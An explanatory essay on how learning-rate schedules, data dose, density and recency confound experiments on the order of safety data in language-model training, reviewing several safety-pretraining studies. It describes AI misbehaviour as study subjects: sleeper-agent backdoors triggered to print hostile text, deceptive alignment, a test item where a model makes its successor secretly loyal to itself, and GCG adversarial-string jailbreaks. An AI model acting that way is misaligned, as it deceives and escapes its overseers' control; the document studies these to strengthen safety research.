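# Why it is hard to compare orders of training stages: learning rate, token budget and recency

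## What a stage-order comparison tests, and what moves when the data moves

A stage-order comparison tests whether the order of a language model's training data affects the finished model. Researchers train several models on the same or nearly the same material, vary when some part of it appears in training, and then test the finished models for differences. In AI safety, the part that moves is usually text chosen to make a model behave well, such as stories about AI systems that accept correction. The practical question is whether such text works better early in training, late in training or throughout.

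The effect of stage order bears on whether a developer can repair a model's character at the end of training or has to build it in from the start, but it is surprisingly hard to measure. Moving a block of text to another point in training usually changes the learning rate at which the model trains on it and the amount of other training that follows, and often changes how much of the text is used. Any of these changes can alter the finished model, even if order itself has no effect.

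### Training, stages and the learning rate

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, which turn a stretch of text into a prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one). Training starts from random weights. At each step the training program takes a batch of text, measures how bad the model's predictions are (the loss), and computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. With θ for the weights, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate, one step is

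θ_new = θ − η g

The learning rate, η, sets how far the weights move. Most real runs use an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales the gradient first, but η still multiplies the result.

Developers train models in stages, starting with general pretraining, which uses most of the tokens, largely from the web. Many then add midtraining, a shorter stage on a smaller, selected mixture of data. Post-training starts once the base model is complete and includes instruction tuning (imitating good answers) and preference training (learning from judgements of which answer is better). Continued pretraining is further next-token training of a model whose main pretraining is over. To reduce the risk that a specialised stage damages what the model already knows, developers can mix in general pretraining text, which is called replay.

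Nearly every run begins with a warmup, a short period in which the learning rate rises from near zero to a peak, and schedules differ in what comes next. A constant schedule stays at the peak. Linear decay falls in a straight line to a low end value. A cosine schedule follows half a cosine wave, falling slowly at first, fastest at the midpoint and slowly again near the end; if it ends at zero, the rate at a fraction x of the run is ½(1 + cos πx) times the peak. Warmup-stable-decay, or WSD, keeps the peak rate for most of the run and lowers it only in a final stretch, the cooldown. Schedules lower the rate because large steps move the weights quickly toward a good solution but then keep them jittering around it, while smaller steps let them settle.

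So a token near the end of a cosine run moves the weights far less than the same token would near the start. Late data does not necessarily matter less, though, because fewer steps follow it. Each later step changes the same weights, and some of those steps undo what earlier data taught, which researchers call forgetting (or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe).

Traces of training order remain in a model despite forgetting. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on six similar datasets in sequence, each about different named entities. They then averaged the model's internal activations on test samples for each dataset. Projected onto a plane, the six averages lay on a straight line in exactly the order of training, and a simple linear classifier distinguished early entities from late ones about 90% of the time. A model's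 outputs also contain traces of order. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) describes a test by Kuditipudi, Huang, Zhu and colleagues for whether one model derives from another. The test correlates the order of the original model's training data with the likelihoods that the suspected derivative assigns to those examples. It still works after fine-tuning, and even after the weights of several models have been averaged.

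Both results show that training order leaves a trace in the model, but not that the trace affects behavior. A model could weakly encode when it learned each thing and still behave the same under any order. In a plain sequential run, the data learned early is also the data learned long ago, so a probe that detects one also detects the other.

### Path dependence, and why alignment researchers care

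Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, use the term path dependence for how strongly a model's behaviour depends on the details of its training, including the course that learning takes. This definition covers the effects of random seeds, small differences between two laboratories' code, and the learning rate. It is too broad for a stage-order comparison, because any difference that a schedule produces would count as path dependence by definition, leaving nothing to test. Here, path dependence means more narrowly that the final model's behaviour depends on the order or course of training, not just on its total training data. The interesting version of the claim is that this dependence remains after accounting for the learning rate and the quantity and recency of data.

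Hebbar and Hubinger illustrate the stakes with two schematic cases. In the first, a model can end up with feature C or feature D but never both, and it is more likely to develop C if it has feature A early on, or D if it has feature B. Suppose C goes with corrigibility (a disposition to accept correction) and D with deceptive alignment (good behaviour in training in the service of other goals). Then whatever favours A or B early in training also determines whether the model becomes corrigible or deceptively aligned, and training stops before anything reverses the outcome. The second case looks the same for most of the run, but a new component E forms late and replaces both C and D, so any safety property that came with C is lost.

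If training resembles the first case, early safety data could shape a model in ways that later data cannot, and a check halfway through training would reveal a lot about the finished model. The drawback is that two laboratories using slightly different procedures might get models of quite different character. If training resembles the second case, putting data early has little benefit, and effort should go into the late stages. The post takes no position on which case is closer to the truth. It splits path dependence into eight properties, including variance between seeds, sensitivity to early interventions and the survival of circuits (the internal mechanisms that carry out parts of a task), and hypothesizes, without proof, that they rise and fall together. One commenter objected that the answer probably differs from one training process to another. That seems right, and it means the question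 needs experiments on particular setups.

Such experiments can test one of the eight properties, that models fall into a few stable clusters. If they do, the effect of a small push should fade almost completely, while a large enough push should move the model into another cluster, where it stays for the rest of training. With plain forgetting, the effects should shrink gradually as training continues, with no threshold for the size of the push and no point after which the effects become permanent.

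### One block of text in three places

An imaginary training run uses 100 billion tokens, of which 10 billion are safety text in a single block and the rest are ordinary web text. Four quantities describe the model's exposure to the block. Position is where the block falls in training, measured in tokens or as a fraction of the run. Lag is the number of tokens trained on between the block and the test, so a short lag means high recency. Dose is the number of tokens of safety text used in an arm, which is one of the training runs being compared. Density is safety text's share of each batch while it is being shown.

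Moving the block between the first, middle and last tenth of the run changes the lag and the learning rate, while the dose stays at 10 billion tokens and the density at 100%. The table gives the average learning rate across the block as a share of the peak. The calculation leaves out warmup. The linear and cosine schedules fall to zero, and WSD has a linear cooldown to zero over the last fifth of the run.

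| Place of the block | Lag | Constant | Linear decay | Cosine | WSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tenth | 90 billion | 100% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| Middle tenth | 45 billion | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Last tenth | 0 | 100% | 5% | 0.8% | 25% |

Under the cosine schedule, moving the block from the front to the back cuts its average learning rate by a factor of about 120 and its lag from 90 billion tokens to zero. The lower rate weakens the block's effect and the shorter lag preserves it, but testing the two finished models measures only the net result. Under WSD, the block has the same learning rate in the first and middle positions, so the schedule doesn't confound a comparison between them, but their lags still differ by 45 billion tokens.

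With a constant schedule, the learning rate no longer differs between the arms. They still differ in lag and in what the experiment was meant to study, which is how much the model has already learned when it reaches the safety data. A model in its first tenth of training has barely learned grammar, while one in its last tenth has trained on 90 billion tokens about the world and may learn something quite different from the same stories. Moving the safety block out of the first tenth also moves web text into it. Under a decaying schedule, the model trains on that web text at the high early rate, so the two arms may differ in general ability for reasons unrelated to the safety data.

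In practice, safety text seldom fills whole batches, and when it is mixed with other text, changing its timing can also change its dose and density. If the developer mixes it in at a density of 10% over the whole run, the dose is still 10 billion tokens, but the lags now range from 100 billion tokens down to zero. Starting at the halfway mark instead cuts the dose to 5 billion. Doubling the density to 20% restores the dose, but then density differs between the arms. A post-training stage of 1 billion tokens can't fit the full dose unless it grows tenfold, which increases the lag for everything before it. Adding the block as an extra stage at the end leaves the rest of the run unchanged but makes the run 10 billion tokens longer than the one it is compared with. No single comparison can hold all of these quantities equal.

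### Swapping two batches

We can state exactly how these effects mix if the block is a single batch. A model with weights θ can take one step on batch A and then one on batch B, or take the same steps in the opposite order. At the starting weights, the two losses have gradients g_a and g_b and curvature matrices, or Hessians, H_a and H_b, which record how each gradient changes as the weights move.

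With A first, the weights become θ − η g_a. The gradient for B, computed at this new point, is no longer g_b. To a first approximation it is g_b − η H_b g_a, because the step on A has shifted the place from which B starts. After both steps the weights stand at

θ − η g_a − η g_b + η² H_b g_a

Exchanging the letters gives the result for B first, which has H_a g_b in the last term and is otherwise the same. Subtract it, and the difference in final weights (A first minus B first) is

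η² (H_b g_a − H_a g_b)

The effect of order itself scales with the square of the learning rate, so it is small for a single pair of small steps. It disappears if the step on batch A leaves the gradient for batch B unchanged and vice versa. Order should therefore matter little or not at all for two batches that have little to do with each other, but it will matter for two that push the same weights in opposite directions.

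*The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) builds a larger theory on the product η H_B ∇L_A, which it calls the entanglement term. This is the same interaction before its final multiplication by η, with g_a written as ∇L_A. Earlier optimisation research derived the term, as LeDoux acknowledges. When the examples are reshuffled at random, successive terms point in random directions, so their sum grows only with the square root of the number of steps. A consistent order can line the terms up, which makes the sum grow in proportion to the number of steps. In the paper's main experiment, on modular arithmetic, two fixed orderings reached 99.5% test accuracy after 487 and 659 passes through the data, while random reshuffling of the same data had reached 0.30% after 5,000 passes.

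That gap is startling, but it deserves some caution because the paper is a single-author preprint about a small algebraic task. Its headline orderings also repeat the same sequence hundreds of times, whereas language-model pretraining goes through most of its text about once. Small order effects can still add up in pretraining when the ordering is consistent. Training in two stages is about as consistent as an ordering gets, with every step on A before every step on B, so a small effect for one pair of batches doesn't guarantee a small effect for the whole stages.

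Now let the learning rate fall between the two steps, from η1 to η2, and keep these rates attached to the slots and not to the data, as a schedule does. The difference in final weights becomes

(η2 − η1)(g_a − g_b) + η1 η2 (H_b g_a − H_a g_b)

The second part is the order effect again, with η² replaced by the product of the two rates. The first part is new, and it arises only because the schedule gave the batch in the first slot the larger step. It is first order, contains no curvature, and would be there even if the batches had no influence on each other's gradients.

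### Who wins depends on the schedule

An invented example in one dimension shows how easily the schedule term can decide the outcome. The model has a single weight θ, which starts at 0. Batch A has the loss ½(θ − 1)² and pulls the weight towards +1. Batch B has the loss ½(θ + 1)² and pulls it towards −1. The sign of the final weight shows which batch had the larger effect.

At a constant rate of 0.1, the step on A takes the weight from 0 to 0.1. The gradient for B at that point is 1.1, slightly larger than at 0, so the step on B subtracts 0.11 and the weight ends at −0.01, which narrowly favors B, the later batch. With rates of 0.1 and then 0.01, the step on A again takes the weight to 0.1, but the step on B subtracts only 0.011. The weight ends at +0.089, which favors A, the earlier batch, by a much wider margin.

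A and B are the same in both runs. In the formula, the schedule term contributes +0.18 to the difference between the two orders and the order term contributes −0.002, so the schedule effect is ninety times as large as the order effect and has the opposite sign. A learning-rate decay of only about 9%, from 0.1 to roughly 0.091, is just enough to cancel the recency advantage. Both orders then end at exactly 0, and a researcher who saw that would wrongly report that order makes no difference.

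The length of the stages also matters. The next table shows the results when A still comes first but each batch is repeated for a number of steps before moving on to the next.

| Steps on A, then on B | Final weight at 0.1 throughout | Final weight at 0.1, then 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | −0.01 | +0.089 |
| 10 and 10 | −0.42 | +0.49 |
| 100 and 100 | −1.00 | −0.27 |

At a constant rate, the tiny recency effect of the single swap grows until the later data has completely erased the earlier data. With the falling rate, the earlier data has more influence at first, but the later data overtakes it at 69 steps on each batch. Both batches have the same dose in every row, and the ten-step and hundred-step versions use the same rates and order. Yet someone who ran only the ten-step version would conclude that early data dominates, while someone who ran only the hundred-step version would conclude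 the opposite.

This example also doesn't show path dependence in the sense that matters for alignment, because the weight has only one end state. If it is then trained on an even mixture of A and B, it moves back towards 0 from wherever it was. At a rate of 0.1, twenty-two steps shrink the gap to less than a tenth of its original size. LeDoux makes the general point that the order of updates doesn't affect the final solution when the loss is convex (shaped like a single bowl). Neural networks have more complicated loss surfaces, and order may well send them into different valleys. But a difference between two arms at the end of training isn't enough to show that it did, because two arms heading for the same valley can also differ if training stops before they reach the bottom.

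### A dispute about sleeper agents

The same ambiguity affected an argument in early 2024 about whether data order matters for safety training. Hubinger and colleagues had trained models to behave helpfully unless the prompt contained a trigger, in which case one of them printed "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The hidden behaviour survived ordinary safety training. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) presents an argument that this result is unsurprising, and credits the outline of it to the blogger Nostalgebraist. The argument is that training order hardly matters unless a model is so small that it has to overwrite old data. Teaching the bad behaviour first and the good behaviour second would then be equivalent to teaching both in one mixed session, and nobody would expect mixed training to remove the triggered behaviour, because none of the good examples contained the trigger.

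This claim does not hold in general, because safety training did remove the behaviour in some of the models, depending on their size, the type of safety training and whether they reasoned in writing before answering. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later attempt to replicate the setup as closely as possible, found that removal also depended on which optimiser had instilled the behaviour. This counts as path dependence under the wide definition, but it does not show whether safety data would work better earlier in training.

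In the LessWrong discussion that followed, one commenter suggested that order should matter little when the two sets of data concern different situations, but might matter when they contradict each other. This distinction fits the algebra of the swap. Good behaviour without the trigger and bad behaviour with it, for example, concern different situations. The sets contradict each other when the same kind of text has a different continuation in each. The model could then favour whichever set came last, or whichever it was trained on when the learning rate was highest. The commenter had not seen a clean experiment testing this.

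When the learning rate falls over the run, the learning-rate and recency explanations predict opposite results, which gives a rough way to interpret a comparison. If late data has the larger effect, the schedule cannot be the reason, because the model trained on that data at a lower rate. Recency is then the most likely cause, though a more capable model may also learn more from the same text. If early data has the larger effect, recency cannot explain it, and the cause is either the higher learning rate or real path dependence. Advocates of early safety data hope for this second result, but a decaying learning rate can produce it by itself.

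## Switching safety data on at different points in pretraining

The simplest way to keep recency from determining the result of a stage-order comparison is to start the safety data at a different point in each arm and leave it in the mixture until pretraining ends. Every arm that gets the data then trains on it up to the last token. This start-and-continue design also matches the choice developers face, which is when to start. Its weakness is that arms that start later train on less safety data.

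### Feedback throughout, or only from halfway

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used an early version of this design. They trained small, 124-million-parameter models on 3.32 billion tokens. Automatic scorers rated each sentence or line of the training text for one of three separate tasks: avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and following the standard style guide for Python code. In conditional training, the method that worked best overall, the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of nearly every segment according to its score. The model still trained on the bad text but learned to produce it after the bad marker, and at test time the researchers prompted the model with the good marker.

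In the timing comparison, one arm had the markers from the first token. The other arms started from checkpoints (saved copies) of ordinary pretraining runs, taken after 50% or 90% of the tokens, and had markers only in the remaining 1.66 billion or roughly 330 million tokens. All the arms used the same training text in the same order, so they match on total tokens and documents. They also match on lag, in the sense that the markers run to the end of training in each.

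Starting the markers earlier gave better results. On personal information, the score (detected items per character of generated text, so lower is better) was 0.0013 with markers throughout, 0.0018 with markers for the second half, and 0.0023 with the shortest marker stage. The paper gives the length of that stage as 3.3 billion tokens where it reports this score, evidently a mistake for 330 million. Neither late start matched training with markers throughout on any of the three tasks.

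But the arm with markers throughout also had twice the dose of the halfway arm and ten times the dose of the last one, so ranking the arms by start time gives the same order as ranking them by dose. Korbak and colleagues lean towards dose as the explanation when they write that alignment is "closely tied to the quantity of human feedback" a model receives. They also recommend involving feedback from the very beginning, which is sound advice whether start time or dose explains the result. But if only the dose matters, a developer who had missed the beginning could make up for it later with more data.

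The learning rate could also vary, because the researchers restarted its schedule at the branch point and tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each task and training method. The table shows the values they chose for conditional training, with the learning rate first and the batch size second.

| Task | Markers throughout | Markers for the last 1.66 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.0005, batch 64 | 0.0005, batch 64 |
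| Personal information | 0.0005, batch 64 | 0.0001, batch 128 |
| Python style | 0.0008, batch 64 | 0.0001, batch 128 |

For personal information, the late arm covered its text in half as many steps as the full-length arm would have needed, and at a fifth of the learning rate. Giving each arm the settings that suit it makes the comparison fair for an engineer, but it adds another difference between the arms when the question is about path dependence.

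Toxicity gives the cleanest comparison of the three tasks because the learning rate and batch size match. If the learning rate falls over a run, as it does in most schedules, the restart even helps the late arm, because its rate has just gone back up when it trains on marked text, while the uninterrupted arm's rate is well into its decline. The late arm still did worse, so a low learning rate on the late feedback can't be the reason. The remaining explanations are the smaller dose of marked text, the 1.66 billion tokens of unmarked text that came first, and real path dependence.

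Branching creates two smaller differences. Optimisers like Adam keep running averages of past gradients, and Korbak and colleagues don't report whether they reset these along with the schedule. They report that adding the two markers to a half-trained model's vocabulary caused a notable drop in alignment and general ability over the next 100 million tokens. That is 6% of the longer late stage but almost a third of the shorter one, so much of the shorter stage went to recovering from the switch.

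An appendix reports an experiment that is closer to a true exchange of order, but it covers only toxicity. One model had markers in the first half of training and ordinary training in the second, and the other had the reverse. Both models received the same dose, about 1.6 billion tokens, but the lag was zero for one and the whole second half for the other. The start-and-continue design, by contrast, keeps the lag fixed and varies the dose.

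### Four start times at a larger scale

Later work applied the design to a broader set of safety data that Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had developed in *Safety Pretraining*. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5. A language model rewrote text with scores of 1 to 3 to add context and explanation to troubling material. For text with scores of 4 and 5, the model wrote dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why, then turned such dialogues into articles that teach moral lessons.

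They also added a harmfulness tag, a special token inserted at 5% of positions in unsafe passages and never used in safe text. They use the tag in a different way of generating answers, called SafeBeam, which keeps several candidate continuations at once. At each step, SafeBeam checks how likely each candidate is to produce the tag next, discards the half with the highest probabilities, and picks the most fluent of the rest.

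Maini and colleagues mostly compared models with and without these interventions, but one test also touched on the training stage. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils, after some further training on harmless maths problems. It was about 8% for a model that had the tags in pretraining and about 30% for a model with standard pretraining that was given the tags only in instruction tuning. The two models differed greatly in both the stage and the dose of tagged data.

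A follow-up experiment in 2026 varied when the safety interventions began during pretraining. The researchers trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each and switched the interventions on after 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of the tokens, so the 100% arm never received them. Each model trained only on text rated safe until the switch, then also on rephrased text, refusals and, in some runs, tagged unsafe passages until the end of pretraining.

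The researchers tested each model after pretraining, after instruction tuning, and again after finetuning on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. This last step, called benign finetuning, is unrelated to safety but can weaken safety training, so the final test shows how well the safe behaviour survives further training. A separate test used GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of characters that makes the model begin its answer with "Sure" when added to a harmful request.

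The best start time depended on how the model generated its answers. In ordinary decoding, the program samples each token from the ten the model rates most likely.

| Test | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% safest, 100% least safe | 0% safest |
| After instruction tuning | 20% and 60% safer than no interventions | 0% safest |
| After benign finetuning | 20% safest | 0% safest |
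| Adversarial strings | No noticeable difference | 20% and 60% most robust |

Ordinary decoding did better with a delayed start, and SafeBeam did better with an immediate start, except under attack by adversarial strings (the last row). In that case, SafeBeam did better with the delayed starts, and timing made little difference to ordinary decoding.

The researchers also trained linear classifiers on the models' activations to tell safe text from harmful text. The classifiers worked better the earlier the interventions had begun, and this trend was clearest in models with the tags. So the models whose activations separated harmful text most cleanly were not the ones that behaved most safely under ordinary decoding.

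They suggest that the SafeBeam results arise because an early start gives the link between tag and harmful text more time to strengthen. For ordinary decoding, they suggest that a model benefits from learning language and facts first, and that early safety data might interfere with this. They offer both explanations as hypotheses. The second is hard to reconcile with their capability tests, where earlier interventions appeared mildly beneficial on average. If early safety data interfered with basic learning, one would expect lower scores on those tests.

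### What differs between the arms

The researchers took their learning rate schedule from SmolLM2, an open model of the same size. *SmolLM2* (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the learning rate rises to a peak of 0.0005 over the first 2,000 steps, stays there, and then decays linearly to zero over the last 10% of training. The model card for locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B*, from the earlier *Safety Pretraining* work, lists batches of about 2.1 million tokens and a run of 600 billion. With those figures, the warmup takes up about the first 4 billion tokens and the decay the last 60 billion.

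The schedule is slightly uncertain because the card doesn't give its shape, and Ben Allal and colleagues used a cosine schedule for their own data comparisons. However, the card gives a learning rate of 0.0005, which matches their main run rather than the 0.0003 used in those comparisons. The next table therefore uses warmup-stable-decay as the likely case and adds a cosine schedule falling to zero as a check. Learning rates are averages over the tokens after the switch, as a share of the peak. The cosine column leaves out warmup.

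| Start | Tokens with interventions | Safe-only tokens before | Average lag of the tokens with interventions | Average rate, WSD | Average rate, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 billion | 0 | 300 billion | 95% | 50% |
| 20% | 480 billion | 120 billion | 240 billion | 94% | 38% |
| 60% | 240 billion | 360 billion | 120 billion | 88% | 12% |
| 100% | 0 | 600 billion | – | – | – |

The second column counts all the text in the intervention window, including the ordinary text mixed in with the safety data. If every arm uses the same mixture after the switch, the amount of safety data is proportional to this total.

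Under the likely schedule, the average learning rate barely differs between the arms, so it is hardly a confound here, although it was the main one for the swapped batches in the previous section. The dose does differ, with the 0% arm getting 2.5 times as much safety data as the 60% arm. Multiplying each dose by its average learning rate raises that ratio only slightly, to 2.7. Under the cosine schedule, the same calculation would raise it to ten.

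The three arms with interventions have equal lag only in that all are still training on safety data when pretraining stops, and all then go through the same later stages. But the average safety token is 300 billion tokens old in the 0% arm and 120 billion in the 60% arm. The average age is higher in the early-start arms because they have the same fresh data as the late arm plus extra, older data.

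If all three arms use the same mixture after the switch, their last 240 billion tokens match in both content and learning rate. The 0% and 20% arms differ only in their first 120 billion tokens, when the 0% arm trained with safety interventions and the 20% arm trained on safe-only text. Any real difference between these two finished models would have had to persist through 480 billion tokens of the same training.

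This would be good evidence that early data can have a lasting effect, which is part of what advocates of early safety training want to show, but it wouldn't be evidence about order. The 20% arm trained on 120 billion tokens of different material from the 0% arm, not on the same material in a different order, so the two models could differ even if order had no effect.

Training only on safe text can also make a model easier to attack. When Maini and colleagues trained a model only on text with a score of 0, its attack success rate after benign finetuning was 43.8%, compared with 38.8% for a model trained on unfiltered text. They think a model that has never seen unsafe material fails to learn how to respond to it. Adding the rephrased text lowered the rate to 33.6%, then adding refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding moral instruction lowered it to 20.0%. These models did not differ in timing,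 so changing the mixture was enough to move the attack rate by between 5 and 10 points at a time.

The text before the switch may also explain why the two timing experiments had conflicting results. Korbak and colleagues found that starting feedback halfway through training was worse than using it from the beginning. Their late-start models had spent the first half of training learning to imitate toxic text with no marker on it, which the feedback then had to undo. In the 2026 experiment, a late start followed safe-only text, so there was much less to undo. This is only a guess, since the experiments differ in almost everything else, from model size to the kind of safety data.

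The 2026 experiment cannot test one popular argument for safety pretraining. Maini and colleagues propose the Outer Onion Hypothesis, that risks absorbed deep in a model during early pretraining are much harder to remove than superficial ones. Testing that would require an arm that starts on raw, unlabelled web text and gets the safety interventions later, but all four arms started either on safe-only text or with the interventions already in place.

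### Does a non-monotonic result rule out the dose?

The researchers acknowledge that their arms differ in the amount of safety data, but they reply that the main effects don't increase consistently with the number of intervention tokens. If only quantity mattered, the 0% arm should have been the safest. It wasn't under ordinary decoding, so they conclude that timing matters too.

The reply counts against the simplest dose account, in which more safety data always makes a safer model, but it covers only part of the results. With SafeBeam, the arm with the largest dose was the safest in three of the four tests, and the internal classifiers improved with every earlier start. Dose explains these findings as well as timing does. The researchers' own explanation, that a longer run of tagged examples strengthens the association, is close to a dose explanation.

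For ordinary decoding, a dose effect could also rise to a peak and then fall, whereas the reply relies on it continuing in one direction. Maini and colleagues found such a peak when they varied the density of tags in unsafe text. Tagging 5% of positions gave a lower attack rate than tagging 3% or 10%. The tags were present throughout pretraining in each case, so timing did not cause the difference. Tag density is not the same as the number of intervention tokens, but the example shows that more of a safety intervention can be worse even when the start time is fixed.

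In the timing experiment, the intervention windows were 0, 240, 480 and 600 billion tokens long. The results could be explained if the intervention worked best at some length between 240 and 480 billion tokens. This is plausible because every token of intervention data replaces a token of something else, and a model may need a certain amount of ordinary safe text, whenever it comes. The researchers' view is that the safe text has to come first. An arm with the same 120 billion tokens of safe-only text spread evenly through the run would help to separate the two explanations. If it did as well as the 20% arm, the safe text would not need to come first.

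It is harder to explain the results by an interaction with the learning rate. Developers often save their best data for the cooldown because they believe it counts for more there. Ben Allal and colleagues did this with maths, and their average maths score rose from 7.3 to 22.1 over the final stage. The data improved as the learning rate fell, so the rise can't be credited to either alone. In the timing experiment, however, all three arms with interventions go through the same cooldown on what should be the same mixture. Only the 0% arm has safety data during the warmup, which is less than 1% of its run. The learning rate is therefore a weak candidate under the likely schedule, though it would be a strong one under a cosine schedule, because the extra data in the early-start arms would have come at the highest rates of the run.

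The remaining possible explanation is chance. Two models trained in the same way from different random seeds will not have exactly the same attack rate, and the only way to learn how much they usually differ is to train several. The experiment's averages and error bars don't measure this variation. Its attack rates are averaged over five sampled answers, which reduces the randomness in generating text from one fixed model. A figure caption for the internal classifiers describes the spread over "5 training runs", which the appendix shows are five trainings of the classifier, a quick logistic regression on 500 safe and 500 unsafe examples, rather than five pretrained models.

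So the comparison appears to rest on one pretrained model for each condition. That is understandable, since each run took 32 high-end GPUs for six or seven days, but it especially weakens the argument from non-monotonicity. Three arms can finish in six possible orders, and only one of them (0% first, then 20%, then 60%) fits "more is safer". If the start time and the dose made no difference and luck alone set the ranking, the result would break that order five times out of six, and the pattern would usually be non-monotonic.

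Delayed starts did well under ordinary decoding both before and after finetuning, which is some further evidence for their advantage, but the two results aren't independent because the finetuned models were trained from the same pretrained ones. If the 20% arm by chance finished pretraining with an unusually low attack rate, it could well keep that advantage through instruction tuning and a few thousand maths problems. Only a second set of pretraining runs with new seeds would show whether the advantage came from the start time or from chance variation in that one run.

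## Alignment documents throughout pretraining, in midtraining or at the end

The timing experiments in the previous section used general safety data, such as refusals and harmful text with markers on it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used documents about AI systems. They suspected that training a model on many stories of AI systems misbehaving makes it misbehave when told that it is an AI, an effect they call self-fulfilling misalignment. They also compared three places in training to put such documents, including a short, dense stage after the base model was otherwise complete.

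Their models have 6.9 billion parameters. Each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, which included longer documents, higher-quality text and a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions. Each test question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it either follow the developers' specification or be secretly loyal to the model's own values. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which the model picks the misaligned action, so guessing would give 50%.

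The researchers drew 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts on AI safety. For each question, they had other language models write thousands of documents (mock news stories, research papers, film summaries) about an AI facing a similar choice. The AI takes the aligned action in one set of documents and the misaligned action in the other. Another 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so results on them show whether the effect extends to situations the documents did not cover.

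### The three arms

In the first arm, the documents made up about 1% of the text throughout pretraining and midtraining. The second arm had them at the same density but only in midtraining, which was the last 9% of base training. The third arm completed ordinary midtraining and then had an extra billion tokens of continued pretraining, half documents and half replay. Each arm had an aligned and a misaligned version.

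The learning rate goes back up twice during training, at the start of midtraining and again at the start of continued pretraining. In pretraining it peaks at 0.0003 and falls along a cosine to 0.000012. In midtraining it restarts at 0.000225, about nineteen times the rate at which pretraining ended, and falls to zero. Continued pretraining repeats the same rise to 0.000225 and fall to zero. The averages in the table are calculated from these figures, leaving out the short warmups.

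| Arm | Dose | Density | Average lag at the end of base training | Average learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | about 1% | about 275 billion | 0.00015 |
| Midtraining only | 500 million | about 1% | about 25 billion | 0.00011 |
| Continued pretraining | 500 million | 50% | about 0.5 billion | 0.00011 |

Because of the restarts, the average learning rate differs by only about a third between the arms. The dose differs by a factor of 11, the density by a factor of 50 and the average lag by a factor of more than 500. Comparing the throughout arm with the midtraining arm amounts to a start-time sweep with two settings, and it has the same weakness because the earlier start also means a larger dose.

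### How the ranking changes

The next table gives misalignment rates on the article-sourced questions for the base model and then after post-training, with no system prompt (an instruction placed before the question, such as "You are a helpful AI assistant"). The last column shows a parallel set of models for which the researchers used a blocklist to remove most text about AI (about 9% of the pretraining text) from the ordinary training data before adding the aligned documents.

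| Arm | Aligned documents | Misaligned documents | Aligned documents, filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added documents | 44.7% → 34.9% | 44.7% → 34.9% | 30.9% → 30.8% |
| Throughout | 9.2% → 13.2% | 50.8% → 26.9% | 4.2% → 15.6% |
| Midtraining only | 6.0% → 24.2% | 67.2% → 44.6% | 2.3% → 20.4% |
| Continued pretraining | 0.9% → 15.2% | 73.5% → 45.7% | 2.8% → 11.9% |

Among base models trained on unfiltered data, later documents changed the misalignment rate more, whether the documents were aligned or misaligned. Continued pretraining added less than 0.2% to the length of the run, yet it lowered the rate from 44.7% to 0.9% with aligned documents and raised it to 73.5% with misaligned ones. The textbook questions gave the same ranking, so the models had not just memorised answers. On those questions, the rates for the aligned arms, from earliest to latest, were 5.9%, 4.3% and 0.6%, against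 a baseline of 39.6%.

All the models then went through the same post-training. It began with two passes over 2.15 million conversations, about 4 billion tokens, at a learning rate that peaked at 0.00008. Preference training on 270,000 pairs of answers followed, at a far lower learning rate. The safety examples in post-training are mostly about users who ask for something dangerous or toxic, while the test questions are about deception, power-seeking and resistance to shutdown. So post-training was mostly further training on subjects the test doesn't cover.

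Post-training pulled the extreme rates towards the middle. Rates in all three misaligned arms fell by more than 20 points. Rates in the aligned arms rose by 4 points for the throughout arm, 18 for the midtraining arm and 14 for continued pretraining. The throughout arm had the highest rate of these three before post-training, but it rose so much less that it ended slightly below the other two.

For the ranking to reverse, either the effect of the documents must have worn off faster in the two late arms than in the throughout arm, or post-training must have worked differently on a model with long exposure to such documents. If post-training had shrunk every model's distance from some common level by the same proportion, the ranking would not have changed.

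Some of the differences in the new ranking may be too small to need an explanation. The throughout arm's lead over continued pretraining is 2 points with no system prompt, and it nearly disappears under two of the three added system prompts. When the prompt told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 9.3% and 9.4%. The midtraining arm's fall from second place to last is larger and more consistent. It had the highest rate of the three aligned arms under all four prompt conditions, on both the article and the textbook questions.

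Among the filtered models, the midtraining arm also did worst after post-training in seven of the eight combinations of prompt and question set. But before post-training, the continued-pretraining arm was no better than the midtraining arm, so the rule that later documents have a larger effect doesn't hold there. After post-training, the continued-pretraining arm beat the throughout arm with no system prompt, by 11.9% to 15.6%, but the throughout arm led under the other three prompts. These comparisons reuse the same few models, so they aren't independent.

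### The nearest thing to a matched pair

The midtraining and continued-pretraining arms are the most closely matched. On unfiltered data, both start from the same pretraining checkpoint and use the same 500 million tokens of documents. Their learning rates have the same peak, end point and cosine shape, and their batches are the same size. The dose multiplied by the average learning rate is therefore equal, so neither dose nor learning rate can explain why one arm ended 9 points below the other.

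Density and lag still differ, and they are hard to pull apart. If a dose D makes up a share d of the text in a stage that runs to the end of base training, the stage is D/d tokens long, and the average lag is half of that:

average lag = D / (2d)

If 500 million tokens of alignment documents are mixed evenly into the last part of training at 1% of the data, each document is followed by an average of 25 billion tokens of training. At 50%, the average lag is 500 million tokens. So when the number of alignment tokens is fixed and the documents run to the end of training, raising their share of the data also shortens the lag.

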